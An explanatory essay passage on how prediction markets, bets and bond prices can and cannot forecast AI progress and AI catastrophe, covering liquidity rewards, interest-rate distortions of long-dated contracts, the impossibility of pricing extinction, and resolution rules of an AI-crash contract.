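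By 2026, anyone could add rewards to any Polymarket contract without the exchange's permission, but nobody could take them back if the market failed to attract interest (van Haaster, *Polymarket Opens the Pipes*). A reward of $30 a day may no longer get noticed. In May 2026, 0xinsider's *Liquidity rewards is now live* listed $1,000 a day on a peace deal between the US and Iran, $100 on the fall of the Iranian regime, and about $44 on the next day's high temperature in Boston.

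The clearest example of rewards increasing liquidity comes from a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027. On 17 February 2026, somebody added about $70,000 in rewards. Telonex's *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market* compared the order book in the week before with the three days after. The quantity on offer at the best prices rose more than 23-fold, and pushing the price up by a cent became nearly eight times as expensive. The share of the time that a trader could buy $100,000 of Yes rose from 4% to 100%. The number of active market makers went from 302 to 639 in two days.

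The spread was already as narrow as the exchange allows, so it didn't change, and measuring liquidity by the spread alone would have missed the whole effect. Three days is too short to show whether the market makers would stay once the rewards ran out.

Trading fees reduce liquidity. Qin and Yang estimate that effective spreads widened by about 0.8 cents when Polymarket phased in fees in early 2026. A sponsor who subsidizes liquidity on an exchange that charges fees is therefore paying partly to offset them.

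### Hedgers, gamblers and prizes

Most financial markets don't need a charity to pay for accurate prices, because some traders are willing to lose a little on average. Hanson notes in a 2003 paper that stock and commodity exchanges usually exist to let people hedge, which means taking a position that pays out when something else goes wrong for them. A farmer who sells her wheat in advance gives up some possible profit for a safe income. Informed traders earn money from people like her, and their trading makes the price more accurate. Gamblers play a similar role in sports betting. *When should prediction markets be subsidized?*, a post on the research forum Ethereum Research, observes that serious policy markets have neither hedgers nor gamblers, and argues that public or philanthropic money should sometimes take their place.

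AI could eventually create demand for hedging. A bookkeeper or a training college might buy contracts that pay out if bookkeeping employment collapses. Empiricrafting finds too little of this demand so far to get a market going. Hedging would also distort the forecast somewhat. Bookkeepers might pay 25 cents for a contract with a 20% chance of paying $1, because it pays just when they need the money. The price may then stay near 25 cents, and a dashboard that shows this as a 25% probability would overstate the danger to their jobs.

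Prizes don't require anyone to take the other side of a bet. Metaculus pays people for accurate forecasts in its labour tournament, whereas Polymarket rewards people for keeping offers open, whether or not the price turns out to be right. But the Metaculus prize fund is only about $320 per question, and a forecaster who finds a large error can't earn more by staking more. The LessWrong plan would have spent about $5,500 on each market. Nobody has yet shown which method gives better AI forecasts for the same money.

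### A tight spread with nothing new behind it

The reader who objected to the Empiricrafting proposal described a market funded by a few like-minded sponsors as "three rooms agreeing out loud". Polymarket's reward formula could produce this because it pays for offers close to the current midpoint, so a program can earn money by copying the existing price and posting offers on either side of it. If ten programs do this, the order book will be deep and the spread narrow, but the forecast will be the same as it was before the rewards. The Jesus contract is an extreme case, since its new market makers could not have learned anything useful from research.

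A deep order book still gives someone who disagrees with the price something to trade against. A robotics engineer who thinks a price is badly wrong can make very little by trading against $1,596 of visible orders, but she could earn more than her salary if $100,000 were on offer. So the objection is strongest where there is little to find out, or where the people who know most can't or won't trade. That is a greater worry for the date of AGI than for next year's employment figures, which a diligent researcher can learn something about.

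A sponsor could cheaply test whether liquidity rewards make prices more accurate by writing twenty similar AI contracts that settle within a year and choosing ten at random to receive rewards. If the prices of those ten turned out no more accurate than the others, the rewards would have added only market depth.

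## Contracts that pay out years from now

Even in a deep market, a trader gives up interest while her money is tied up in a contract. Over ten years, that interest can exceed the profit from correcting a badly wrong price, so she may see the mistake and leave it alone.

### The interest-rate band

Suppose a bank pays 4% a year and an exchange pays nothing on open positions. A dollar in the bank grows to 1.04¹⁰, or $1.48, in ten years. A trader who gives an event a 50% chance expects 50 cents from each Yes contract, so buying one beats the bank only if it costs less than 50/1.48, or 34 cents. The same limit applies to a No contract, and since the two prices sum to a dollar, No costs less than 34 cents only when Yes costs more than 66. At any Yes price between 34 and 66 cents, she does better to leave her money in the bank.

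At 4% annual interest, a dollar in the bank grows to $1.217 in five years. If an event five years away has a 1% chance of happening, a No contract pays 99 cents on average, which is worth 81 cents today (99/1.217). Betting against the event therefore beats the bank only if No costs less than 81 cents, which means Yes must cost more than 19 cents, or 19 times the true probability.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derive the general rule. If a dollar earning interest grows to b dollars by the payout date, someone who thinks the chance of Yes is q should buy Yes when its price is below q/b and buy No when the price of Yes is above 1 − (1 − q)/b. The table shows the Yes prices at which they would buy neither if the interest rate is 4%.

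| Her estimate | One year off | Five years off | Ten years off |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1–5¢ | 1–19¢ | 1–33¢ |
| 10% | 10–13¢ | 8–26¢ | 7–39¢ |
| 50% | 48–52¢ | 41–59¢ | 34–66¢ |

The band is about 18 cents wide at five years and 32 cents at ten, whatever the estimate, but it isn't centred on the estimate. For a 1% event, 99% of the band lies above the true probability, so the price can be far above that probability but only slightly below it.

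The rule can also be used in reverse, to find the range of estimates at which a given price offers no reason to trade. In the four-contract ladder from earlier, "AGI before 2033" cost 60 cents with seven years to run, so people with estimates between 47% and 79% had no reason to trade. For "before 2030", at 45 cents, the range was 36% to 53%. The median date could therefore be as early as around the end of 2029 or as late as some time after 2032, instead of the start of 2031. The LessWrong discussion *No, the Polymarket price does not mean we can immediately* includes a suggestion for a widget that would calculate such ranges from the price, fees and interest rate. A dashboard could easily add one.

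These figures assume that traders hold their contracts until the deadline. A Yes contract on AGI can pay out earlier, which makes it somewhat more attractive than the rule implies. Traders can also sell early, but someone who bets against an inflated price then needs other traders to correct it before she sells.

### Why distant long shots tend to be overpriced

The band limits how wrong a price can be, but a price stays too high only if somebody wants to buy at it. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes the economist Antweiler's argument for why buyers outnumber sellers at low prices. Suppose Yes costs 20 cents with a year to go. A trader who thinks the probability is 22% expects to make 2 cents on a 20-cent Yes, a return of 10%. A trader who thinks it is 18% expects to make 2 cents on an 80-cent No, but that return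 of 2.5% is less than the bank would pay, so this trader has no reason to trade.

Some traders buy Yes even though they think the event is unlikely. For months, No cost about 96 cents in Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) points out that this price is consistent with near certainty that he would not, because a No buyer would have earned only about 4.2% for locking up money for most of a year. According to *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, buying Yes is a bet on the demand for cash. If traders want their cash back later in the year, they will sell No for less and the price of Yes will rise. *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate* notes that hopeless candidates for 2024, such as Hillary Clinton, reached 4 or 5 cents because betting against them paid no more than a savings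 account.

This problem especially affects contracts on distant AI disasters, even those short of extinction, after which no payout would be worth anything. If such a contract costs 10 cents and has five years to run, nobody who puts the probability between zero and 12% has a financial reason to trade. A few people who buy for excitement, as a hedge or to make a point could keep the price there. As the deadline approaches, betting against the disaster becomes more worthwhile and the price should fall. The danger would then appear to recede faster than anyone's beliefs had changed.

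Likely events are instead priced too low, so when contracts on the same event have a series of deadlines, prices can be too high for the early dates and too low for the late ones. The resulting timeline would look more spread out than the one traders believe.

### What resolved markets show

Page and Clemen tested their theory on 1,787 markets that each lasted about a month or longer on Intrade, an exchange where people traded on sport, politics and other events. Contracts priced at 20 cents won 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents won 87.4%. Prices in political markets were less accurate, with 20-cent contracts winning only 10.9% of the time. The bias was stronger more than 100 days before a market closed, and higher trading volume didn't reduce it.

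Comparing accuracy at different times before settlement can mislead if the questions differ. Schwarz's Asterisk analysis found similar accuracy 90 days and 30 days before settlement, which is surprising because two more months of news should improve forecasts. He explained on Hacker News that the two groups contained different questions, and that the right test is to follow the same markets over time. When he did this with data from other prediction markets, forecasts were more accurate at 30 days.

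*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) ran that kind of test on Kalshi. Among contracts that traded throughout their last ten days, the average error shrank each day and dropped steeply on the last. But prices of long shots were too high even then. Across 46,282 contracts that closed by April 2025, people who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money. Ten days' interest at 4% is about a tenth of a cent per dollar, so locked-up money can't explain such losses. The paper can reproduce the pattern by assuming that traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. The bias looked weaker in 2025 than in 2024, but it appeared every year.

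A cheap contract on AI in 2031 could have both problems, since its buyers may overrate small chances and its potential sellers would give up five years of interest. The two are hard to separate in market data. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) notes that the bias can also change with the balance between private information and noise, which shifts as news arrives.

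Gebele and Matthes tried to isolate the effect of interest on prices using Polymarket contracts that had stayed at 90 cents or more for a week. Each extra 100 days to settlement was associated with about 1.7 cents more underpricing. They used the highest prices at each time to settlement to estimate the return traders required, which averaged between 3% and 7% a year. Adjusting for this return removed 48% to 88% of the pattern. However, they excluded markets whose prices later reversed sharply, including some favourites that went on to lose, which may make the remaining favourites look more underpriced than they were.

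Interest also accounts for little of the total error in their results. The Brier score was 0.03 in the last 30 days and 0.11 more than 180 days out, but adjusting for interest improved the 0.11 by less than 1%. Most of the additional error was ordinary uncertainty about events further away.

Maresca controlled for that uncertainty by simulating 400 markets, each with ten AI traders. The traders received equally good information whether the payout was four days or two years away. For events with a true chance of 5% or 95%, the longer wait raised the average error from 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points. An extended version of Antweiler's model predicted a bias of about 6 points, and the interest-rate band would have allowed 7. The effect was probably small partly because the traders sought only to maximise their wealth, so none bought long shots for fun. Real AI markets probably have more such buyers,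 and many of their contracts run for longer than two years.

### Interest on open positions

The most direct fix is to pay traders interest while they wait. Kalshi began doing this in October 2024 at 4.05%. It now pays 3.50% on cash and open positions to eligible US users with an average monthly balance of at least $250. If a bank pays 4% and a position keeps roughly the value its owner paid for it, Kalshi's interest lowers the price ceiling for the five-year contract on a 1% event from 19 cents to about 4. The ten-year price band around 50% narrows from 34–66 cents to 47–53.

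Traders with better uses for their money will still stay away. Someone who compares the bet with a stock fund expected to return 10% a year would wait until Yes reached 30 cents to bet against the 1% event, or 39 cents if Kalshi paid no interest. Kalshi can also change its interest rate at any time, whereas a ten-year bond fixes the return in advance. Kalshi pays interest on a position's current value, so a trader who bet against early AGI would earn less interest whenever exciting AI news lowered the price of her contracts.

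In Maresca's simulation, interest reduced the additional error from 0.72 to 0.12 points and raised the share of traders' wealth in long-dated contracts from 17% to 62%. Evidence from real markets is weaker. Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, yet Page and Clemen still found the bias. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts stayed closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, but the exchanges also differ in their users, fees and questions.

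Polymarket pays 4% a year, but only in selected markets. One list of eligible events in its documentation has 13 entries, all about elections, political leaders or the war in Ukraine. A trader who holds both Yes and No in an eligible market earns 4% whatever the outcome, so she might demand a higher return before putting money into an AI market that doesn't pay the 4%. Gebele and Matthes raise this possibility but don't yet see it clearly in the data.

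### Getting the money back sooner

Exchanges can also free some of a trader's money before an event settles. In some Polymarket events with three possible winners, someone who holds No on A and No on B will collect at least $1, because A and B can't both win. She can swap the pair for $1 in cash and a Yes on C. Gebele and Matthes found smaller discounts in such markets, especially those with many outcomes. A market on the year AGI arrives could work this way, but a deadline ladder couldn't, because more than one of its contracts can pay out.

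Manifold has used loans, which return part of a trader's stake while her bet is still open. If a site lent back 1% of the remaining stake each day, she would have half her original stake back in about ten weeks and could bet it again. Traders then give up much less by waiting, but someone who bets the same money several times can lose more than she has. A real-money exchange would have to collect that debt, which a play-money site can write off.

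Another idea is to replace one long contract with a chain of short ones. In a five-year chain, the first contract would pay the price of the second after one year, the second would pay the price of the third a year later, and so on until the fifth paid out on the event itself. No contract would tie up money for more than a year, but the price ceiling would be the same as for a five-year contract, because buying one link is much like buying the five-year contract and selling it after a year. If the event has a 1% chance, the last contract can reach 5 cents before betting against it earns more than a bank deposit. A trader who expects that price will let the fourth contract reach 8 cents before betting against it, and by the same reasoning the third can reach 12 cents, the second 15 and the first 19.

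Yearly contracts on whether a disaster happens that year would at least settle on facts and build up a track record, but they wouldn't remove the upward bias in prices. If the true risk were 1% a year, each contract could still trade at 5 cents, and five in a row would imply about a 23% chance of disaster over five years instead of about 5%.

### Betting on a later forecast

A contract can also pay out early if it resolves on a forecast of a distant event. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* includes the option "Metaculus will predict AGI before 2030", which resolves Yes if the Metaculus estimate is earlier than 2030 at any point in 2026. The estimate was May 2033 when the market's creator wrote the rule in December 2025. By mid-2026, it had moved to November 2030, less than a year after the cutoff.

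Traders don't have to wait until 2030 for this payout, so interest hardly matters. But a trader convinced that AGI is twenty years away should still buy Yes if she expects an impressive new model to excite forecasters for a week. Because Yes pays even if the estimate dips below 2030 only briefly, the price can also be well above the chance that the estimate will be below 2030 at the end of the year. Using the average estimate for December would fix that problem, but traders would still be predicting forecasters' opinions, not when AGI will arrive.

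Bets on a later forecast are more useful when its forecasters will know something decisive, as in Alexander's oil example. By December, Metaculus forecasters will have seen another year of AI progress, but they still won't know when AGI will arrive. If they share a mistake, traders can profit by predicting the mistaken forecast, and the contract's price will repeat the error.

### Forecasting without a stake

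Metaculus avoids the interest problem because its users don't stake money. Someone who thinks an event in 2040 has a 1% chance can forecast that without giving up years of interest, so the site can show 1% where a market might stay at 20%.

However, she has little reason to work hard on that estimate. If the question is scored only when it resolves, she must wait until 2040 to learn how she did, and by then she may have lost interest or the site may have closed. A $1,000 prize paid at the start of 2040 is worth about $600 today at 4% interest. A careless estimate also loses few points when the probability is low. Under a logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 3% when the truth is 1% loses only about 0.01 points on average, a tenth of what the exaggerated forecast lost in the die example. She may benefit more from agreeing with respected colleagues, and she doesn't have to wait years for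 that benefit.

Sarma and colleagues recommend supporting tournaments on intermediate milestones, which would score forecasters sooner. The scores would help identify people who follow AI closely, but a forecaster could win prizes for predicting next year's benchmark results without thinking much about 2040.

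## Why a market cannot price human extinction directly

Traders give up interest on money tied up in a long-dated contract, which can badly distort its price, but a contract on human extinction would fail even if interest rates were zero. Suppose a Yes contract pays $1 if AI kills everyone before 2031. If that happens, nobody will be left to collect the dollar, and otherwise the contract pays nothing. A buyer loses money in every future where people are alive to use it, so even a trader who is certain of extinction should not pay anything for the contract.

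Even a trader who puts the chance of extinction at 90% should be willing to bet against it. A No contract pays $1 in every future she lives to see, so at 95 cents it looks like a sure profit to her, just as it does to someone who puts the chance at 1%. Her only reason to buy Yes would be to resell it at a higher price as alarm spread, and she would need a buyer who ignored the fact that nobody would be alive to collect the payout. If all traders reason like this, the price of Yes stays near zero however likely they think extinction is.

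### What a dollar is worth if the event happens

Extinction is the extreme case of a more general distortion. Let p be the probability a trader gives an event, y the value to her of an extra dollar if the event happens, and n the value of an extra dollar if it doesn't. When she buys a Yes contract, she gains a dollar minus the price if the event happens and loses the price if it doesn't. A small bet breaks even when

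p·y·(1 − price) = (1 − p)·n·price

and solving for the price gives

price = p·y / (p·y + (1 − p)·n)

If a dollar is worth the same either way, y and n cancel and the price equals p. Otherwise the two can be far apart:

| Value of a dollar if the event happens, compared with if it doesn't | Price if traders believe 20% | Price if traders believe 80% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0¢ | 0¢ |
| A tenth | 2¢ | 29¢ |
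| Half | 11¢ | 67¢ |
| The same | 20¢ | 80¢ |
| Double | 33¢ | 89¢ |

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, describe conditions under which a price equals traders' average belief. One condition is that the event affects traders' wealth only through their bets, so they have "no hedging motive". This is a fair assumption for most football bets, but not for bets on whether AI will replace most workers.

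The LessWrong post *Risk Premiums vs Prediction Markets* describes an England fan with $10 who would feel $10 richer if England won and $8 poorer if they lost, and who thinks the two results are equally likely. If a dollar's value to him is inversely proportional to how rich he feels, it is worth ten times as much after a loss (when he feels he has $2) as after a win ($20). He would therefore pay up to 91 cents for a $1 contract on England losing. The market price stays near 50 cents because plenty of people who don't care about England will sell to him for slightly more than that. Hardly anyone would be so indifferent to an AI that transformed the world economy, so there might be nobody to keep the price of a contract on it close to its probability.

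Great abundance lowers the price. If everyone's income doubled, a dollar would be worth half as much by the same rule, and a $1 contract on an event with a 20% chance would cost 11 cents. If people became so rich that extra money could buy nothing more they wanted, the price would be zero, as it is for extinction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) treats the two cases alike for this reason.

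The risk of mass job loss pushes up the price of a contract that pays out after an AI breakthrough, because people would need the money more. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper written mostly by AI agents, models a breakthrough that makes the economy 50% larger but halves the typical investor's share of it, so the investor's consumption falls by a quarter. Under the paper's assumption about risk aversion, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the investor. If the breakthrough has a 1% chance of happening, the investor would pay about 3 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does.

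The same event could make some traders rich and others poor. Suppose an owner of AI shares and a bookkeeper both think the event has a 20% chance of happening. The owner expects it to double his wealth and will sell Yes at any price above 11 cents, while the bookkeeper expects it to halve her income and will pay up to 33 cents. Both benefit from trading at any price in between. Whether they trade at 15 cents or 30 depends on how much each has to spend, and an outsider couldn't tell from either price that they agree on 20%.

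Nobody can observe y and n directly, so the formula is more useful for finding a range than a single probability. If a contract costs 10 cents and a dollar could be worth from half to twice as much after the event, traders' probability is between 5% and 18%.

AI Impacts points out that the prices of ordinary AGI contracts may be distorted too, because many people think human-level AI could lead to extinction. Suppose traders give AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2031, and think that in a third of those cases it would kill everyone before the contract paid out. If money keeps its value in the other cases, a $1 contract would cost 22 cents instead of 30. If traders grew more worried and raised the third to a half, the price would fall to 18 cents. A dashboard would then show AGI becoming less likely, even though traders still gave it a 30% chance.

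### Why Manifold's extinction markets still show positive odds

Manifold has many markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity by a given year, and their prices are above zero. When Kendiukhov posted a list of AI doom markets on LessWrong, a reader replied that many of them were in effect "mana-weighted polls", since nobody could benefit from a Yes. A person who buys Yes with 1,000 mana is publicly stating her concern, and her statement gets ten times the weight of one backed by 100 mana. She gives up little by doing so, because she couldn't have turned the mana into cash anyway.

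Other users could bet against her and push the price to zero. One reader of the forecasting newsletter post *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* had seen people bet against extinction with the comment "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead". But the reward is small and may take decades to arrive, which discourages people from betting against any unlikely event far in the future. The price therefore depends on how many people want to express concern and how many think the points are worth the effort.

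The newsletter post proposes $1 million of liquidity for each of 100 AI questions on Polymarket. This could attract better-informed traders to questions about survivable events, but it would probably make the price on extinction less informative, because people could earn much more by buying No, whatever they thought of the danger, and would still have no reason to buy Yes. The same reader raised another problem, with questions about whether the world's population will fall by 10% within five years. Traders who buy Yes can collect if a war or a pandemic causes the fall, but not if AI kills everyone, so the price leaves out the cause that many of them fear most.

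No one can check these markets' accuracy either, because every one that settles will settle as No. Metaculus has the same problem, even though its users stake no money. Under its logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who honestly gives extinction a 10% chance scores −0.105 if humanity survives, while one who says 0.1% scores −0.001. The honest forecaster would score better if humanity died out, but nobody would be left to award the points. She may still report her true estimate, but the scoring gives her no incentive to do so.

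### Paying the believer first

A reader of Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias suggested a way around the payout problem. Someone who doubts the danger lends money to a believer, who repays it with interest only after the supposed end of the world. The believer can spend the money before then.

Suppose the doubter hands over $1 and the believer promises to repay m dollars if they are both alive at the end. If she puts the chance of extinction at p, she expects to repay (1 − p)·m on average. Let R be what a dollar would have grown to by then in an ordinary investment. She breaks even when (1 − p)·m = R, so the highest multiple she should accept is

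m = R / (1 − p)

Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction can take money now and repay it only if humanity survives. If the money earns no investment return, she should agree to repay up to twice what she received. The same calculation with the doubter's lower probability gives the smallest multiple he should accept. His minimum is below her maximum, so the two can always find terms if they trust each other.

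In 2024, Greg Colbourn made a bet on human extinction with a donor. Colbourn thought AI had about an even chance of killing him before the end of 2027, while the donor put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million. The donor paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe the donor €20,000, adjusted for inflation. The donor expected to earn about 5% a year after inflation elsewhere, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000 over the same period. At that return, Colbourn breaks even on average if the chance of extinction is 40%. His own estimate was higher, so he could expect to come out ahead.

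The multiple must also cover the risk that the believer doesn't pay. A doubter who saw no risk of extinction, but thought there was a 10% chance of default, would want at least 1.33 times his money back. Someone who applied the formula literally would read that multiple as a 10% chance of extinction. Collateral could remove the risk of default, but it would make the bet pointless, because if Colbourn had to lock away €20,000 to guarantee the repayment, he could have given €10,000 of it to PauseAI himself and kept the rest.

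Critics of the bet argued that Colbourn could have taken out a loan instead. At 10% a year, roughly the rate he said he paid on loans backed by cryptocurrency, he would have owed about €14,200 on a €10,000 loan by the end of 2027, much less than the €20,000 plus inflation he agreed to repay under the bet. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income, and that he could lose his collateral if cryptocurrency prices fell. He also said that his main motive was to show how seriously he took the danger. The terms are therefore poor evidence of his exact probability of extinction, because part of the repayment bought publicity. If loans were easy to get, competition would push the repayment on such bets toward that on an ordinary loan, and we would learn little from a market in them that we couldn't learn from banks' interest rates.

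### Refuge tickets

Hanson suggested trading something that stays valuable as close to extinction as possible. In *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, he imagines a refuge in a mine, stocked with years of food and power. It houses forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs, and opens every six months for supplies and new residents. A refuge ticket gives its holder one of the amateur places for a set period. Each refuge also has a matching holiday resort with tickets for the same dates.

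The tickets could be made valid only if a particular event happens, such as the US and Russia breaking off diplomatic relations. Suppose traders give this a 10% chance and people would pay $2,000 for the resort stay. The resort ticket should then cost $200. If people would pay $200,000 for a place in the refuge during a disaster and nothing otherwise, and traders expect 5% of diplomatic breaks to lead to disaster, the refuge ticket should cost 10% × 5% × $200,000, or $1,000. If the refuge ticket's price then doubles and the resort ticket's doesn't, traders have raised their estimate of the chance of disaster after a break to 10%. If both prices double, traders probably just think a break is more likely. Hanson would also trade tickets conditional on different policies, to see which policies traders expect to prevent disasters.

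One reader objected that the people in power would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. In a follow-up, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson answered that the prices are useful as long as there is a substantial chance that the refuge will honour its tickets, and that comparisons between policies go wrong only if this chance depends on the policy. Doubts about admission would still lower the price, just as a smaller danger would, so the prices are better for comparing policies than for measuring the danger. The refuge would also need a subsidy, because ticket sales wouldn't cover its costs.

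For AI, a greater weakness is that the refuge has to work. A mine might protect people from an engineered pandemic, but probably not from a hostile AI that controlled everything above ground and could wait for them to come out. A ticket would be nearly worthless against such an AI, so traders would pay little for one even if they thought that scenario was likely.

Stuart Armstrong raises a different objection in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*. Traders who overestimate the danger lose money over time, but those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. If the true risk were 1% a year, traders who thought it was zero would have a 90% chance of getting through ten years unharmed, and would have more money to trade with by then. Ordinary markets have the same problem with rare crashes, but crashes recur. Armstrong would therefore prefer markets on near misses, such as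 nuclear accidents or conventional wars involving nuclear powers, which happen often enough that traders who underestimate the risk would lose money too. Somebody would still have to estimate how many near misses there are for each catastrophe.

### Doom swaps

Wealthy believers in AI doom could ask a bank to design a contract. The blog Strange Loop Canon describes two possibilities, an "AI Collapse Linked Note" and a "Perennial AI Doom Swap". In the swap, the buyer pays regular premiums and receives a payout if a stated event occurs. The premium would be a running price for AI disaster, much as a fire insurance premium reflects the risk of fire.

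These contracts can work only if the event leaves the bank solvent and the buyer alive. They could cover a costly failure of AI systems or a collapse in one industry, but they are no better than a Yes contract if everyone dies at once.

The blog's author first thought that believers could profit by betting that other people would come to share their fears. If they expected a panic before the end, they could buy options that pay out when share prices crash, then sell them at a profit while money was still useful. But this would require some warning signs, and they might run out of money if the panic took years to arrive. The author eventually agreed with the pessimists that no bet works for a sudden, unforeseeable end. Even when there is a warning, the price of such options measures the chance of a panic, which could happen without a real danger.

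### What interest rates might reveal

If people who fear extinction can borrow instead of betting, their fears should affect interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and developed it in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Their example is someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within a year. At an interest rate of zero, she can borrow $10 and expect to repay only $5 on average. Borrowing remains attractive until the rate reaches 100%, when she would owe double what she borrowed, as in the simplest doom bet. If most people thought like her, few would save and many would want to borrow, so interest rates would rise. Unlike a Yes contract on extinction, the loan also benefits her before the disaster.

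People who expect to be much richer soon also have little reason to save. Economists combine the two effects in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, or the rate after inflation, and g is the growth rate. ρ is how heavily people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it, and σ is how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, annual growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, while growth of 30% implies 31%. An extinction risk of 5% a year would add about 5 percentage points to ρ, and so to the interest rate.

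Chow and colleagues put published AI timelines into a fuller version of this model. They gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, rising later to 4%. If it arrived, it had a 15% chance of killing everyone and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30%. The model's 30-year real interest rate was 5.9% with these assumptions and 2.8% without transformative AI. With a 50% chance of arrival by 2027, the rate was 13 percentage points higher than it was without transformative AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, so they concluded that either investors didn't expect transformative AI soon or the bond market was badly wrong.

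The model by Chow and colleagues gives almost no information about extinction in particular. When they raised the chance that transformative AI would kill everyone from zero to 100%, the 30-year rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. If the market rate reached 6%, investors could be expecting either extinction or great wealth. Rates also move for reasons unrelated to AI. The 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attributed mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks.

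A reader of their post objected that bond traders had no probability of transformative AI in mind, so prices couldn't reveal one. Others answered that traders read about AI like everyone else, and that plenty of people at the trading firm Jane Street read LessWrong. But another commenter pointed out that Jane Street doesn't make bets on interest rates that take years to pay off. To move the bond market, someone who knows about a danger must also be willing to commit a great deal of money for a long time.

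Growth may also reduce the value of money less than the model assumes. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI let people buy an extra fifty years of healthy life, they might want to save more, not less. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* thought that new goods had historically lessened the fall in the value of extra spending without reversing it. On that view, low rates are still some evidence that investors don't expect AGI soon, but nobody can calculate a date from them.

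Even the direction of AI's effect on interest rates is in doubt. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca found that a race to build up wealth before AI arrives could raise one-year rates to 10–16%, without any fear of extinction. A year later, Maresca published a model in which the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may enrich people who own risky assets while people who buy safe bonds fall behind. Those who expect to become poorer save more, which pushes rates down.

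### What bonds did when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi studied how US government bonds moved before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, long-term yields (the interest rates implied by bond prices) fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They compared these movements with those around 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they estimated the chance of a movement this large arising by luck at about 4% for the 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% for 30 days on either side.

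They then divided the releases by whether the Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier or later afterward. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases followed by an earlier date, but not around the other 13. Dropping any one release made little difference, even GPT-4, which came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank had shaken the bond market.

These results are the opposite of what Chow and colleagues would predict if faster progress made investors expect doom or explosive growth. For a simple version of their theory to explain the results, the average release must have lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the annual chance of extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reduction in that chance would total almost 3 points. Investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 3% a year, then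 lower it each time AI improved faster than expected. Andrews and Farboodi consider the figures surprisingly large and discuss other explanations, including Maresca's.

Bond prices can also be used to test whether extinction risk alone explains the change in yields. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that mature on the same day would both become worthless if humanity died out, so a change in that risk alone shouldn't alter the ratio between their prices. Around the releases, the ratio changed for bonds with nine or more years to run, though the evidence was only marginally significant. This suggests that something else was moving yields, perhaps lower expected inflation.

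Another possibility is that AI makes the US government's finances look safer, but the cost of insuring against a US default showed no matching pattern. The reaction may also depend on the kind of model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. Averaging the two would hide part of the reaction.

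The study is good evidence that AI news affects bond prices, but much weaker evidence about why. A fall in yields after the next major AI release could mean that investors had become less afraid of extinction or more afraid of losing their jobs.

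## AI risk questions that a market can settle

A market can settle a question about AI risk if traders survive to collect their winnings and somebody can check what happened. Stock-market crashes, new laws, pauses in development, job losses and accidents that kill thousands can meet both conditions. But a market with an alarming title can have rules that resolve it based on a different event.

### What counts as an AI crash

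On 10 October 2026, Polymarket posted on X that there was a 6% chance of the AI bubble bursting by the end of the year. By 20 November, a sell-off in AI shares had pushed down the main US stock indexes. The 6% may look like a bad miss, but the contract covered something much worse than a sell-off. ClearMarket's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* reproduces the rules, which require at least three of six events:

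- Nvidia's shares close 50% below their all-time high
- a fund that tracks chip companies closes 40% below its high
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy
- another company acquires OpenAI
- the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip is $1.00 or less for five days in a row
- shares in any one of five hardware suppliers, including TSMC and Broadcom, close 50% below their high

Three of these depend on share prices and could easily happen together, so a deep enough fall in chip shares would settle the contract as Yes. The others are unreliable signs of a crash. Someone could buy OpenAI at a record price during a boom, and H100 rents could collapse because better chips had replaced the H100. The rules also require the events to occur "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe", which could mean the 90 days before 31 December or that the events must fall within 90 days of one another.

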